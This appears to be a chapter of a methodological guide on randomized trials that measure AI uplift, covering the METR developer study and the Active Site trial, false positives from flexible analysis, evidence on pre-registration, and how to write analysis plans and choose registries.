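*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known uplift study to randomize each participant's tasks. Researchers at METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for nearly all of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used a code editor with Anthropic's models of the time.

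Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Each of the 16 developers worked in both conditions, which made the estimate more precise because differences in speed between developers couldn't skew the comparison. The baseline measure was the developer's forecast of how long each task would take without AI. Tasks ranged from minutes to hours, and adjusting for the forecasts removed much of that variation. The adjustment was valid because developers made their forecasts before a coin flip assigned the task to a condition. The coin flips put 136 tasks in the AI condition and 110 in the other, an imbalance that reduces precision by only about 1%.

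The main interval in Becker and colleagues' study treats 246 tasks from 16 developers as 246 separate observations. Allowing for clustering by developer gave similar results, but repeatedly resampling developers and then tasks gave a somewhat wider interval. The researchers justify their choice by noting that they randomized tasks and did not pick the developers at random. This is reasonable for estimating whether AI slowed down these 16 developers, but the wider interval is more appropriate for a claim about experienced developers in general. Since the main interval starts at 2%, a wider one could include zero.

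### Why more tasks made the second study weaker

METR began a larger study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They completed over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results separately:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second study, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
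| Second study, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The interval for the new developers is the narrowest of the three, but METR considers the second study's estimate of the effect of AI unreliable. By then, many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

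The coin flip still made the two conditions comparable for the tasks that developers submitted, but it could not correct for the tasks they withheld. Suppose AI halves the time for 40 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60, for an average saving of 20%. If the developer withholds half of the 40, the study would measure an average saving of 12.5%. Using 80,000 tasks instead of 800 would make the confidence interval much narrower, but the estimate would still be around 12.5% rather than 20%.

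This kind of selection hides the largest benefits, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably greater than its estimates, though it can't say by how much. It is harder to tell whether some other problems raised or lowered the estimates. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to report how long a task had taken, and one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

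The within-person design contributed to the selection problems because it requires every participant to give up AI for half of the tasks. METR considered assigning each developer to one condition for the whole study. Developers would then be less selective about which tasks they submit, but the study would have less statistical power, and people who dislike working without AI would have even more reason not to take part. METR's other options include shorter and better-paid experiments, and fixed tasks chosen by the researchers. Fixed tasks prevent participants from withholding tasks but are less realistic. METR's later pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 gave everyone AI.

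### Looking at the results before the end

A trial can also use fewer participants by stopping early when the answer is already clear. But each look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. A team that tests at the 0.05 level after every quarter of its participants, and stops at the first significant result, will declare an effect 12.6% of the time when there is none. That rate rises to 19% with 10 evenly spaced looks and 25% with 20.

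A group sequential boundary prevents this by setting a stricter threshold at each look, so that the chance of a false positive across all looks is 5%. The two classic versions differ in how strict they are at each look. The table gives the p-value below which a two-sided test is significant at each of four looks.

| Share of participants finished | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.018 | 0.00005 |
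| 50% | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| 75% | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 100% | 0.018 | 0.043 |

A trial that analyzes its data once needs 242 people to detect a doubling from 15% to 30% with 80% power. If it analyzes the data four times, the maximum rises to 248 under O'Brien–Fleming stopping rules and 292 under Pocock rules. If the doubling is real, the trial has about a one in five chance of stopping by the halfway point under O'Brien–Fleming, and nearly an even chance under Pocock. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the better chance of an early warning may justify planning for 44 more people than O'Brien–Fleming requires.

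Trials that stop early tend to overestimate the effect. To cross the O'Brien–Fleming boundary halfway through, this trial would need an observed gain of about 21 points, when the true gain is 15. That result would still be good evidence of uplift, but a poor estimate of its size. A team should be more reluctant to stop early when it sees no uplift than when it sees a gain, since half a trial can easily miss a real danger.

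Early looks are possible only if results arrive gradually. Because the Active Site participants all worked through the same eight weeks, few final results would have been available early enough to spare anyone the work. A team that wants to take early looks needs to enroll people in waves.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking dropouts, suspiciously fast answers and actual use of AI throughout the trial, with thresholds set in advance for pausing it. These checks don't raise the false-positive rate as long as nobody uses them to compare results between arms.

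### Trials that outlast the models

Even a trial that stops early may finish after the model it tests is out of date. Luca Righetti, who worked on the Active Site trial, writes in an essay for METR that companies typically have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to release, and that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

Righetti proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, and more often later. Companies would keep using benchmarks for each release and use the trials to check whether the benchmarks were still accurate. This would leave some extra risk for a few months between trials. Righetti accepts this risk if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, but not if it can't withdraw the model, as with published weights, or if the stakes are too high to wait.

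The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money, and notes that most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is cheap. Testing several models together also takes fewer participants, because the models can share a control arm. Four separate trials with 121 people per arm would need 968 people. One trial of four models needs about 550 for the same precision, with a control arm twice the size of each AI arm. But an unusually weak control arm would make all four models look dangerous at once.

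Righetti suggests a "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting as new models appear, for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. With group sequential boundaries, researchers could report on each model as soon as the evidence was strong enough, then assign new participants to its successor. But these boundaries assume that every interim analysis tests the same effect, so each model needs its own arm and boundary. If researchers upgrade the AI arm partway through, they estimate the average effect of a mixture of models. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through their study, though only 11% of participants used it.

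A continuous trial also can't reuse its control arm indefinitely. People become more skilled with technology, and search engines add AI features, so "internet only" in 2026 differs from the same condition in 2025. Researchers need to compare each model's users with control participants from the same months, so sharing a control arm saves fewer participants.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest relying less on new trials. They would use past studies to estimate how uplift changes with benchmark scores, predict each new model's uplift from its scores, and reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold. This would be much faster, but it needs results from many comparable studies. Two trials a year with three models each would supply six data points a year, too few to estimate the separate influence of several benchmarks. The predictions would be least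 reliable for the models that matter most, because a new model may be more capable than any in the past studies, and a benchmark can't distinguish between recent models if they all score near the maximum.

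## How flexible analysis creates false positives, and how far pre-registration prevents them

A significance level of 0.05 limits false positives to 5% only if the team runs a single test and would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Suppose a trial measures five unrelated outcomes, the AI system affects none of them, and the team tests each at 0.05. Each test has a 95% chance of giving a non-significant result, so all five do so 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. In the other 23% of trials, the team has at least one false positive it could report as a finding. A correction for multiple tests would fix this, but only if it includes all five tests, and readers who see one result may not know about the other four.

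Outcomes in real trials are usually related, which lowers the chance that a trial has at least one false positive. If chance puts more capable people in the AI arm, they tend to do better on every outcome, so false positives often occur together. Five tests still produce an average of one false positive for every four trials, but the false positives are concentrated in fewer trials.

| Correlation between each pair of outcomes | Chance of at least one false positive in five tests |
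|---|---|
| 0 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 13% |
| 1 | 5% |

### Choices in an uplift trial

Measuring several outcomes is only one source of flexibility. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) uses the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for all the decisions that researchers make while collecting and analyzing data, such as whom to exclude and when to stop. The table gives examples for an uplift trial in which the AI system has no effect. In each row, the team can report either of two analyses, and the last column gives the chance that at least one is significant at 0.05.

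| Decision | The two options | Correlation between the tests | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which task counts | Either of two unrelated tasks | 0 | 10% |
| Which model version counts | The whole trial, or only the half that ran after a model update | 0.71 | 8% |
| Where to set the pass mark | A score that 30% of people reach, or one that 20% reach | 0.76 | 8% |
| When to stop | At 20 people per arm, or at 30 if the first test is not significant | 0.82 | 8% |
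| Whom to include | Everyone, or the 84% who attended regularly | 0.92 | 7% |

All of these options are easy to defend. People who missed half the sessions barely used the AI system, and an outdated model isn't the one policymakers are worried about. The choice of whom to include adds the fewest false positives because the two analyses share most of their participants.

The danger comes from combining the choices. A team with the last four choices and five outcomes has 80 possible analyses. If these were all independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 98%. They overlap heavily, so the true chance is lower, but it can't be below the 23% that five unrelated outcomes produce alone.

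Flexible analysis can also hide a real effect. Suppose the AI system does help, and a trial has 80% power on each of five outcomes that correlate at 0.5. At least one of the five will fail to reach significance about half the time. A developer that hopes to show its model is safe could then report only a nonsignificant outcome.

### From 5% to 61%

Simmons and colleagues measured the effect of common choices by simulating 15,000 experiments for each situation. The basic experiment had 20 people in each of two conditions, and there was never a real effect.

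| What the researcher may do | False positives at 0.05 | False positives at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Test two outcomes that correlate at 0.5, and their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| B. Add 10 people per condition if the first test is not significant | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| C. Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
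| A and B | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

A researcher who uses all four of these freedoms is more likely than not to find an effect that doesn't exist, even though none of them seems alarming alone. An uplift study could easily involve all four by measuring both accuracy and completeness, recruiting a few more people after a disappointing result, adjusting for experience with chatbots, and comparing an older model, a newer model and no AI.

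A stricter significance level reduces false positives but doesn't prevent them. At the 0.01 level, using all four freedoms still produces false positives 21.5% of the time, more than 20 times the stated rate. The 0.005 level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends would lower the figure further, but it can't replace fixing the analysis in advance.

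Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show that flexible analysis can produce absurd results. They reported that students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard a control song (p = 0.040). The numbers in the first version of the report were true, but it omitted that the researchers had checked for significance after roughly every 10 participants, dropped a third song, and collected many other measures. The result also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

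They proposed disclosure as the remedy. Researchers would set a rule for ending data collection before they began, then report that rule, every measure and condition, and the results without any exclusions or adjustments. They rejected a Bonferroni-style correction because nobody can say how many degrees of freedom contributed to a given finding.

### How one honest test can mislead

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that flexible analysis can create false positives even when researchers can truthfully say, as many can, that they ran only one test, because a p-value depends on what they would have done with different data. Calculating it requires knowing which results from other possible datasets would also have counted as findings.

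Suppose half the people in an uplift trial are experienced chatbot users and half are beginners. The team plots the data, sees a larger gap between the arms among beginners, and tests only the beginners. The choice seems reasonable because beginners have the most to learn from an AI system. If the gap had been larger among experienced users, the team would have tested only them, reasoning that they know how to get good answers. The team runs one test either way, but if AI has no effect on anyone, that test will be significant almost 10% of the time, just as if the team had tested both groups and reported the better result.

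Gelman and Loken give an example from two psychology papers on the menstrual cycle, published in the same journal in the same year. One compared women on days 6 to 14 of the cycle with women on all other days, and reported that the first group wore red or pink more often. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25, left out the remaining days, and reported that fertility had opposite effects on the politics of single and married women. Both teams could support their choices with theory and earlier research. Gelman and Loken object that each team had many other reasonable analyses that could have produced a significant result, and had not chosen its analysis in advance. They don't accuse either team of trying many tests and picking the best.

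In 2016, the American Statistical Association stated that valid conclusions require knowing at least how many analyses researchers conducted and which ones. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but thought that readers also need to know which analyses the researchers would have run if the data had been different. Disclosing every analysis they ran can't supply that information, because the researchers themselves may not know it.

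### What pre-registration changes

Pre-registration lets a team answer Gelman's question in advance. If the plan specifies the outcome, participants, test and stopping rule, the team would run the same analysis on any dataset. A test at the 0.05 level then has the intended false positive rate. The plan can include choices that depend on the data, such as using a different test if very few people succeed, because the team can simulate the whole rule and check its error rate.

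Registration doesn't lower the error rate by itself. A team that registers five unrelated primary outcomes and plans to claim success if any one is significant still has a 23% chance of a false positive. But readers can see all five outcomes and apply a correction if the team did not.

Registration also lets readers distinguish confirmatory results, which come from tests the team fixed in advance, from exploratory results, which come from analyses it chose after seeing the data. If the team notices that beginners gained more than experienced users, it can still report this as an exploratory result for the next trial to test.

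A public registry also makes unpublished null results easier to notice. In the earlier example of a hundred small trials, a registry would list all hundred, so readers would know that most of the results were missing. The registry wouldn't show those results, but readers could ask for them. For developers' in-house trials, a restricted record could let a regulator notice missing results and ask for them.

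For studies of dangerous capabilities, the greatest benefit of pre-registration may be protection against false reassurance. A developer that has pre-registered its primary outcome can't switch to a less worrying one after seeing the results without leaving evidence of the switch.

### Heart trials before and after registration

The argument for pre-registration is mostly mathematical. The evidence on whether it works in practice is observational, because researchers or their funders decided whether to register in all the comparisons below.

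*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

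Twelve of the 25 later trials still found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main result afterwards, nearly half of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate of 57%. Seven of the 30 earlier papers hadn't specified a primary outcome.

But other things changed around 2000 too. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute became more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for some other explanations. For example, the share of trials that used a placebo barely changed, from 60% to 64%. They say their design can't show that registration caused the decline. Every later trial was in the registry and no earlier trial was, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from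 the effect of the period.

They also defined registration loosely, since a trial only had to enter the registry before publication. Twelve of the 25 later trials began before 1997, the year of the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov, so researchers must have registered them after the trials had started. The researchers may not have seen any results by then, but registering a trial late gives weaker protection than registering it before the first patient enrolls.

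### Registered reports in psychology

Registered reports go further than ordinary pre-registration, because the journal reviews the plan and, before anyone knows the results, decides whether to publish the study. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

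The 96% success rate is hard to believe as a record of honest tests. Even if every hypothesis were true, the studies would need an average power of 96% to reach it.

The gap between 96% and 44% can't be attributed to pre-registration alone. A registered report also removes the journal's preference for positive results, and reviewers can improve the design before the study begins. Researchers may also choose the format to test riskier ideas or to replicate findings they doubt. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both contributed to the gap, which seems about right.

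### Economics trials with and without a plan

The best evidence on ordinary registration is less encouraging. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) uses 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Economists can register a trial without submitting a detailed analysis plan, and 44 of the 83 pre-registered articles had one.

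One of their methods estimates how many times as likely a significant result was to be published as a non-significant one. A ratio of 1 would mean that significance made no difference.

| Type of trial | Articles | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Not pre-registered | 231 | 1.67 |
| Pre-registered without a detailed plan | 39 | 2.09 |
| Pre-registered with a detailed plan | 44 | 1.38 |

The ratio for all pre-registered trials together was 1.65, practically the same as for the others. Registration alone seems to have made no difference on this measure, whereas trials with a plan had less bias.

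Their second method uses results close to the significance threshold. If researchers adjust their analyses until they reach significance, there should be too many results just above the threshold and too few just below. Registration again made no clear difference. Among pre-registered trials, the share of borderline results that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower in trials with a detailed plan.

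That 10-point difference is weaker evidence for plans than it first appears. Trials with a plan did better than pre-registered trials without one, but not significantly better than unregistered trials. This may be because the 39 trials without a plan were unusually bad. The difference also appeared only at the 5% threshold, not at 10%. Brodeur and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and they call it exploratory.

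### Replication and robustness in 2026

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, 2026) reports attempts to repeat 274 positive findings from 164 papers. The replication teams planned their studies in advance and had other researchers review the plans. They got a significant result in the original direction for 49% of the papers. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The project did not test the effect of pre-registration itself.

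The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effects, so nearly all should have succeeded if the original estimates had been accurate. Flexible analysis is only one likely cause of the shortfall. Others include small samples, unreliable measures, unpublished null results, and differences between the original studies and the replications. Some decline was also inevitable because the replicators selected only positive findings. Feasibility also affected which studies they could repeat, so the 49% may not represent the whole literature.

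The second study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), concerns flexibility more directly. At least five analysts independently reanalyzed the original data behind one claim from each of 100 published studies. About one-third of the reanalyses closely matched the original result, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. Since the data were the same, the differences came from the analysts' choices.

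Pre-registration commits a team to one analysis and so protects the error rate of that test, but another sensible analysis of the same data might still give a different answer. A registered uplift trial is more convincing if its result also holds under other reasonable exclusion rules and pass marks.

### Vague plans and undisclosed changes

Critics often object that a plan can be too vague to constrain anyone. Brodeur and colleagues found registrations that listed outcomes as broad as "health outcomes" instead of specific ones such as "incidence of cardiac arrest". An uplift team that registers "performance on biology tasks" could still choose any of the five outcomes in the first example. Given how pre-registration works, specific plans should constrain researchers more, but Brodeur and colleagues found no clear evidence that trials with more specific registrations had fewer suspicious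 results near the 5% threshold.

Researchers also depart from their plans without saying so. About a third of the results in the pre-registered economics articles concerned outcomes that the registration had not mentioned, and eight articles reported none of their registered outcomes among their main results. Many psychology journals require researchers to point out such changes, but economics journals usually don't. Brodeur and colleagues could detect these changes only because the registrations existed. But doing so took a team reading 83 registrations, and most readers will only notice that a paper has a registration number.

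Some changes to the planned analysis improve it, for example when more people drop out than expected, or when so few succeed that the planned test becomes inaccurate, as happened in the Active Site trial. A disclosed change with a good reason does little harm, particularly if the team makes it before learning which participants were in which arm.

### Registration after a look at the data

A time stamp shows when a team filed its plan, but not what the team already knew. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as pre-registered if its researchers registered it before its listed end date. If they had required registration before the start date, only 29 of the 83 articles would have qualified. They posted their own plan after collecting the test results but, they say, before analyzing them. Because they can't prove they hadn't yet analyzed the results, they describe the whole study as exploratory.

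In many uplift trials, staff can see who is succeeding while the trial is still running. A laboratory supervisor may know within weeks that the AI arm is ahead on one task and behind on another, even if nobody has opened a data file. A plan registered halfway through such a trial is better than none, but what staff have already seen may influence it. Only registering the plan before the first participant starts rules this out. A researcher can still lie about the dates, but registration makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves by accident.

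### Discoveries that nobody planned

Gelman and Loken have mixed feelings about pre-registration. They write that they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses ahead of time, and they do not want "demands of statistical purity to strait-jacket our science". Where new data are easy to collect, they suggest exploring freely in one study and then testing the findings in a second, pre-registered one. They describe a team that found a large, significant relationship between political attitudes and perception, then repeated the study with a fixed plan and a new sample. The team estimated that the second study had over 99% power, but the relationship was not significant (p = 0.59).

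A second study is realistic for a survey but much less so for a laboratory trial as slow and costly as Active Site's. An expensive uplift trial therefore has to include both confirmatory and exploratory analyses, which makes it more important to record in advance which are which.

### A registered bad test

Pre-registration protects a test from flexible analysis, but it can't make the test measure the right thing. A registered analysis still gives the wrong answer if graders reward fluent writing or participants in the control arm secretly use chatbots. Registration may even do harm if it gives a weak study more credibility than it deserves. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that many economists already treat registration alone as a sign of reliable research.

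A public plan at least lets other people object before the trial begins. For example, anyone who reads the plan by Biolo and colleagues can point out the flaw in its test for fake fixes while the test can still be changed. Registered reports make such criticism routine because reviewers examine every plan before the study starts, whereas with ordinary registration it happens only if somebody reads the plan.

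## Writing the pre-registration and the analysis plan

A plan is specific enough if two statisticians working separately could apply it to the same data and get the same answer. The registrations that listed only "health outcomes" would fail this test. Suppose a team plans to give novices ten laboratory sessions to assemble a piece of DNA. Half the novices will have an AI system and internet search, and the other half will have only internet search. The table gives a weak and a strong wording for each item in the team's plan.

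| Item | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | AI affects laboratory performance | A larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm will succeed |
| Primary outcome | Success at DNA assembly | By the end of session 10, the participant has submitted a sample that matches the target sequence exactly, according to an outside sequencing company |
| Sample size | About 300 people, budget permitting | 144 per arm, for 90% power to detect a rise from 15% to 30%, with dropouts counted as failures in both rates |
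| Stopping rule | When there are enough data | Recruitment ends at 288 people or on June 30, whichever comes first. Nobody compares the arms until the last participant finishes |
| Exclusions | People who did not engage | None from the main analysis. A supporting analysis covers people who attended at least nine sessions |
| Missing data | Handled appropriately | Anyone without a valid sample counts as a failure. If the company loses a sample, it tests a stored duplicate |
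| Test | Suitable statistics | One-sided Fisher's exact test at 0.05, and a 90% confidence interval for the risk difference by Newcombe's method |
| Secondary outcomes | Speed and quality | Two, with Holm's correction: submitting any sample by session 5 (Fisher's test), and sessions until success (log-rank test, which includes people who never finish) |
| Subgroups | Who benefits most | One, labeled exploratory: whether uplift differs between weekly chatbot users and everyone else, tested as an interaction in a logistic regression |
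| No material uplift | No significant difference | The upper end of the 90% interval is below 15 percentage points. If it is not, and the main test is not significant, the result is inconclusive |

Several of these items have to be consistent. The sample size and the definition of no material uplift both use a gain of 15 percentage points, the smallest uplift of concern. The 90% interval matches the one-sided test because the interval leaves out 5% at each end. The formula for two success rates gives 131 people per arm, and Fisher's test needs about 13 more per arm.

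*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends listing, before the trial, the ways the AI system might fail to help and how the team would recognize each one. Participants might ignore the system, copy its mistakes or put in less effort because they trust it. If the team plans to log how often participants consult the system, it can later check whether ignoring the system explains a null result.

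### Removing people after random assignment

A rule that excludes participants who "did not engage" can make an AI system appear to provide uplift when it provides none. Suppose the system has no effect and 15% of each arm succeeds. In the AI arm, 44 of the 144 people hardly open the chatbot, and because they are the least motivated participants, none of them succeed. If the team removes them, the AI arm's success rate rises to about 22%. The control arm has no chatbot, so the team can't apply the same rule there. Its unmotivated participants remain in the analysis, and its success rate stays at 15%.

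The safest main analysis keeps everyone in the arm they were assigned to. A supporting analysis can leave people out if the rule for doing so was written in advance and applies equally to both arms. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues counted a session as attended if the participant was there for at least 90% of its four hours. The per-protocol set included people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished all five tasks early. Without the second condition, the rule could have excluded the most capable participants for leaving when they were done. An independent committee of three people applied the rule without knowing who was in which arm.

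### Items that only AI trials need

A plan should give the exact model version, the tools connected to it and any instructions the team added. A product name such as "ChatGPT" or "Claude" is not enough, because developers change models, their hidden instructions and their filters without changing the names. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing many more requests while the team was designing its study, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. The plan also needs a rule for updates, such as "If the developer withdraws this version, every participant in the AI arm will move to its successor on the same day, and the main analysis will still include everyone."

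A team can also define the treatment as whatever models are current. Active Site gave its AI arm all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and added new ones as they came out. GPT-5 arrived on the 28th of the 39 study days, and Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th. Everyone in the AI arm got them at the same time, so the comparison between the arms stayed fair. But the result is the effect of a changing set of models, and it contains little information about GPT-5. A gradual rollout causes a worse problem, because participants in the same arm use different versions at the same time.

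The plan also has to specify which safeguards are on. Active Site ran the models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. This is the right choice for measuring what a model could do for someone who gets past the filters. A trial with the filters on measures the product as most people would use it, but a null result might mean only that the filters worked. If the filters are on, the team should log refusals and count them as part of the treatment. Vaccaro and colleagues would add other conditions that can increase uplift, including fine-tuning, more computing power per answer, and repeated use that gives people time to learn.

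Training matters because uplift depends on how well people use the system. One practitioner at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning about it. If researchers describe the training in their plan only as "a brief introduction", readers can't tell which of these users the study is about. Before random assignment, Active Site gave all participants the same four-hour course on using language models. Anyone who left because they disliked the course did so before being assigned to an arm, so these departures could not unbalance the trial. The drawback is that control participants also learned a skill they were not allowed to use.

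To stop control participants from using AI secretly, Active Site supplied laptops and blocked language models on the laptops and the network, including the AI summaries in search results. It also banned study outside the laboratory. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm admitted to occasionally using AI for help, and leaving them out didn't change any conclusion. Practitioners also suggest an "amnesty" after the trial, in which people can confess without losing pay. Bonuses for success make the problem worse by giving control participants a reason to cheat.

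Some practitioners remove the people who confess, but this has the same flaw as removing those who did not engage. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead recommends keeping everyone in the main analysis and separately estimating the effect on people who follow their assignment. The simplest estimate divides the measured uplift by the difference in AI use between the arms. In the earlier example, a third of the control arm secretly used a chatbot, and the apparent uplift fell from 15 points to 10. AI use therefore differed by two-thirds between the arms, and dividing 10 by two-thirds gives the original 15 points. If only half of the rule-breakers had confessed, the same calculation would have given 12 points.

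Graders should not know which arm produced the work. Laboratory samples are easy to blind. Active Site's participants labeled theirs with secret codes, and two couriers who had no part in the grading or analysis mixed samples from both arms before handing them over. Written answers are harder because chatbots have a recognizable style. The team can remove file information, shuffle the answers, put them all in one plain format, and use graders who have no other role in the study. It can also check the blinding by asking graders to guess the arm. The plan should include the scoring rubric and a minimum level of agreement between graders. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives an intraclass correlation above 0.70 as an example.

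### The order of events

1. Pilot the tasks, the grading and the software with people who will not be in the main trial, and settle the pass mark.
2. Register the hypothesis, primary outcome, sample size, main test and method of random assignment.
3. Recruit people, measure their baseline skill, train them, and then assign them to arms.
4. Run the trial, and record the date and reason for every change to the protocol.
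5. Finish the detailed analysis plan and the code, test the code on data with scrambled arm labels, and register the plan.
6. Unblind the data and run the code.

A team that can write the detailed plan in step 2 should do so. Many teams can't, and Active Site split the work between two records on the registry AsPredicted. It filed number 235922 before participants began any activities. That record included the primary outcome, the choice of a one-sided test, and a z-test as the method. It filed number 249463, the statistical analysis plan, after the trial had started but before unblinding. The second record replaced the z-test with Fisher's exact test and set out most of the subgroup analyses. (Two analyses, of how heavily people used language models and YouTube, came later.)

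The first record gives stronger protection because the team filed it before anyone could have known anything about the results. When the team filed the second, it knew that few people were succeeding, but the analysts did not know which arm those people were in. This is enough to protect the change of test, but it would not have been if the analysts had learned how the arms were doing. The two arms worked in separate spaces, so a casual remark about which room was further along could have revealed this. Hong and colleagues limited this risk by letting only two coordinators know the assignments.

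Writing the code before unblinding has a similar purpose. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that about a quarter of articles have non-trivial coding errors, even in fields that require researchers to share their data and code. A team that has seen the result may look harder for errors if the result is unwelcome. With scrambled labels, the team can correct errors without knowing how each correction will change the result.

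### Registering the random numbers

A team could also bias the random assignment, deliberately or not. A computer's random assignment depends on a starting number called a seed, so a team could try 50 seeds and keep the one that put the most capable people in the arm it favored. Reporting that seed afterwards would not reveal that the team had tried others.

Active Site prevented this by registering times instead of a seed. NIST, the US standards agency, runs a public beacon that publishes a new random number every minute. An independent statistician ran the trial's program, which took its seeds from the beacon at the registered times. If a time is still in the future when the team registers it, nobody can know which number the program will use. Afterwards, anyone can look up the number and rerun the program, which is public.

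This doesn't fix the order of the participant list. If the program assigns the first person on the list to the AI arm, someone could still reorder the list after seeing the number to choose who that person is. An independent statistician makes this unlikely. A team without one could record a digital fingerprint of the list before the number appears, using the method described below for secret plans.

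### Choosing a registry

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* names four registries. They differ mainly in how much information they require and how long a team can keep its record private.

| Registry | Run by | What the team submits | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSF | Center for Open Science | A choice of forms, with attached files | Everyone, or nobody outside the team for up to four years |
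| AsPredicted | A research group at the University of Pennsylvania | One short form | Nobody outside the team until it releases the record, which may be never |
| AEA RCT Registry | American Economic Association | A form for randomized trials in social science, with an optional analysis plan | Everyone, though the team can hide the plan and some details until the trial ends |
| ClinicalTrials.gov | US National Library of Medicine | A structured form for health studies | Everyone |

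AsPredicted is the quickest registry to use, and its short form is easy for readers to check. But because records can stay private forever, a team could register several versions of a plan and release only the one that fits the results, and outsiders can't tell how many trials went unreported. For a developer's safety trials, the AEA registry or OSF is a better choice, since the record eventually becomes public whether or not the developer likes the result.

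The AEA registry already includes studies of AI. One plan, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, describes a trial in a network of schools in Lucknow, India, that randomizes groups of students instead of individuals. Teachers will use Google's Gemini in physics and chemistry lessons for a term, and students will take tests before and after.

A short registration form rarely has room for everything. Hong and colleagues link to a registration appendix and the full analysis plan, both stored outside the registry. Teams that do this should include each file's cryptographic hash in the registry entry, because a website's owner can replace a file without leaving a trace.

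### What the clinical standards add

Medicine has separate standards for planning, analyzing and reporting a trial. SPIRIT is a checklist for the protocol, the full description of a trial that researchers write before it begins. ICH E9, a guideline from an international body of drug regulators and companies, covers the statistics. The terms "full analysis set" and "per-protocol set" come from it, and its 2019 addendum introduced the estimand framework that Active Site used. CONSORT is a checklist for the final report.

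SPIRIT and ICH E9 are most useful to an uplift team before the trial, but CONSORT is also worth reading early, because some of its items require data that nobody can collect afterwards. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) consists of 30 items and a diagram showing how many people enrolled, left and entered the analysis. It adds seven items and a section on open science. According to ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), a summary from a European clinical research network, the additions include data sharing, conflicts of interest and harms. The *CONSORT 2025 editable checklist* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also requires researchers to report fidelity, meaning whether participants received the treatment as intended. In an uplift trial, that would include reporting model updates, refusals and participants who never opened the chatbot.

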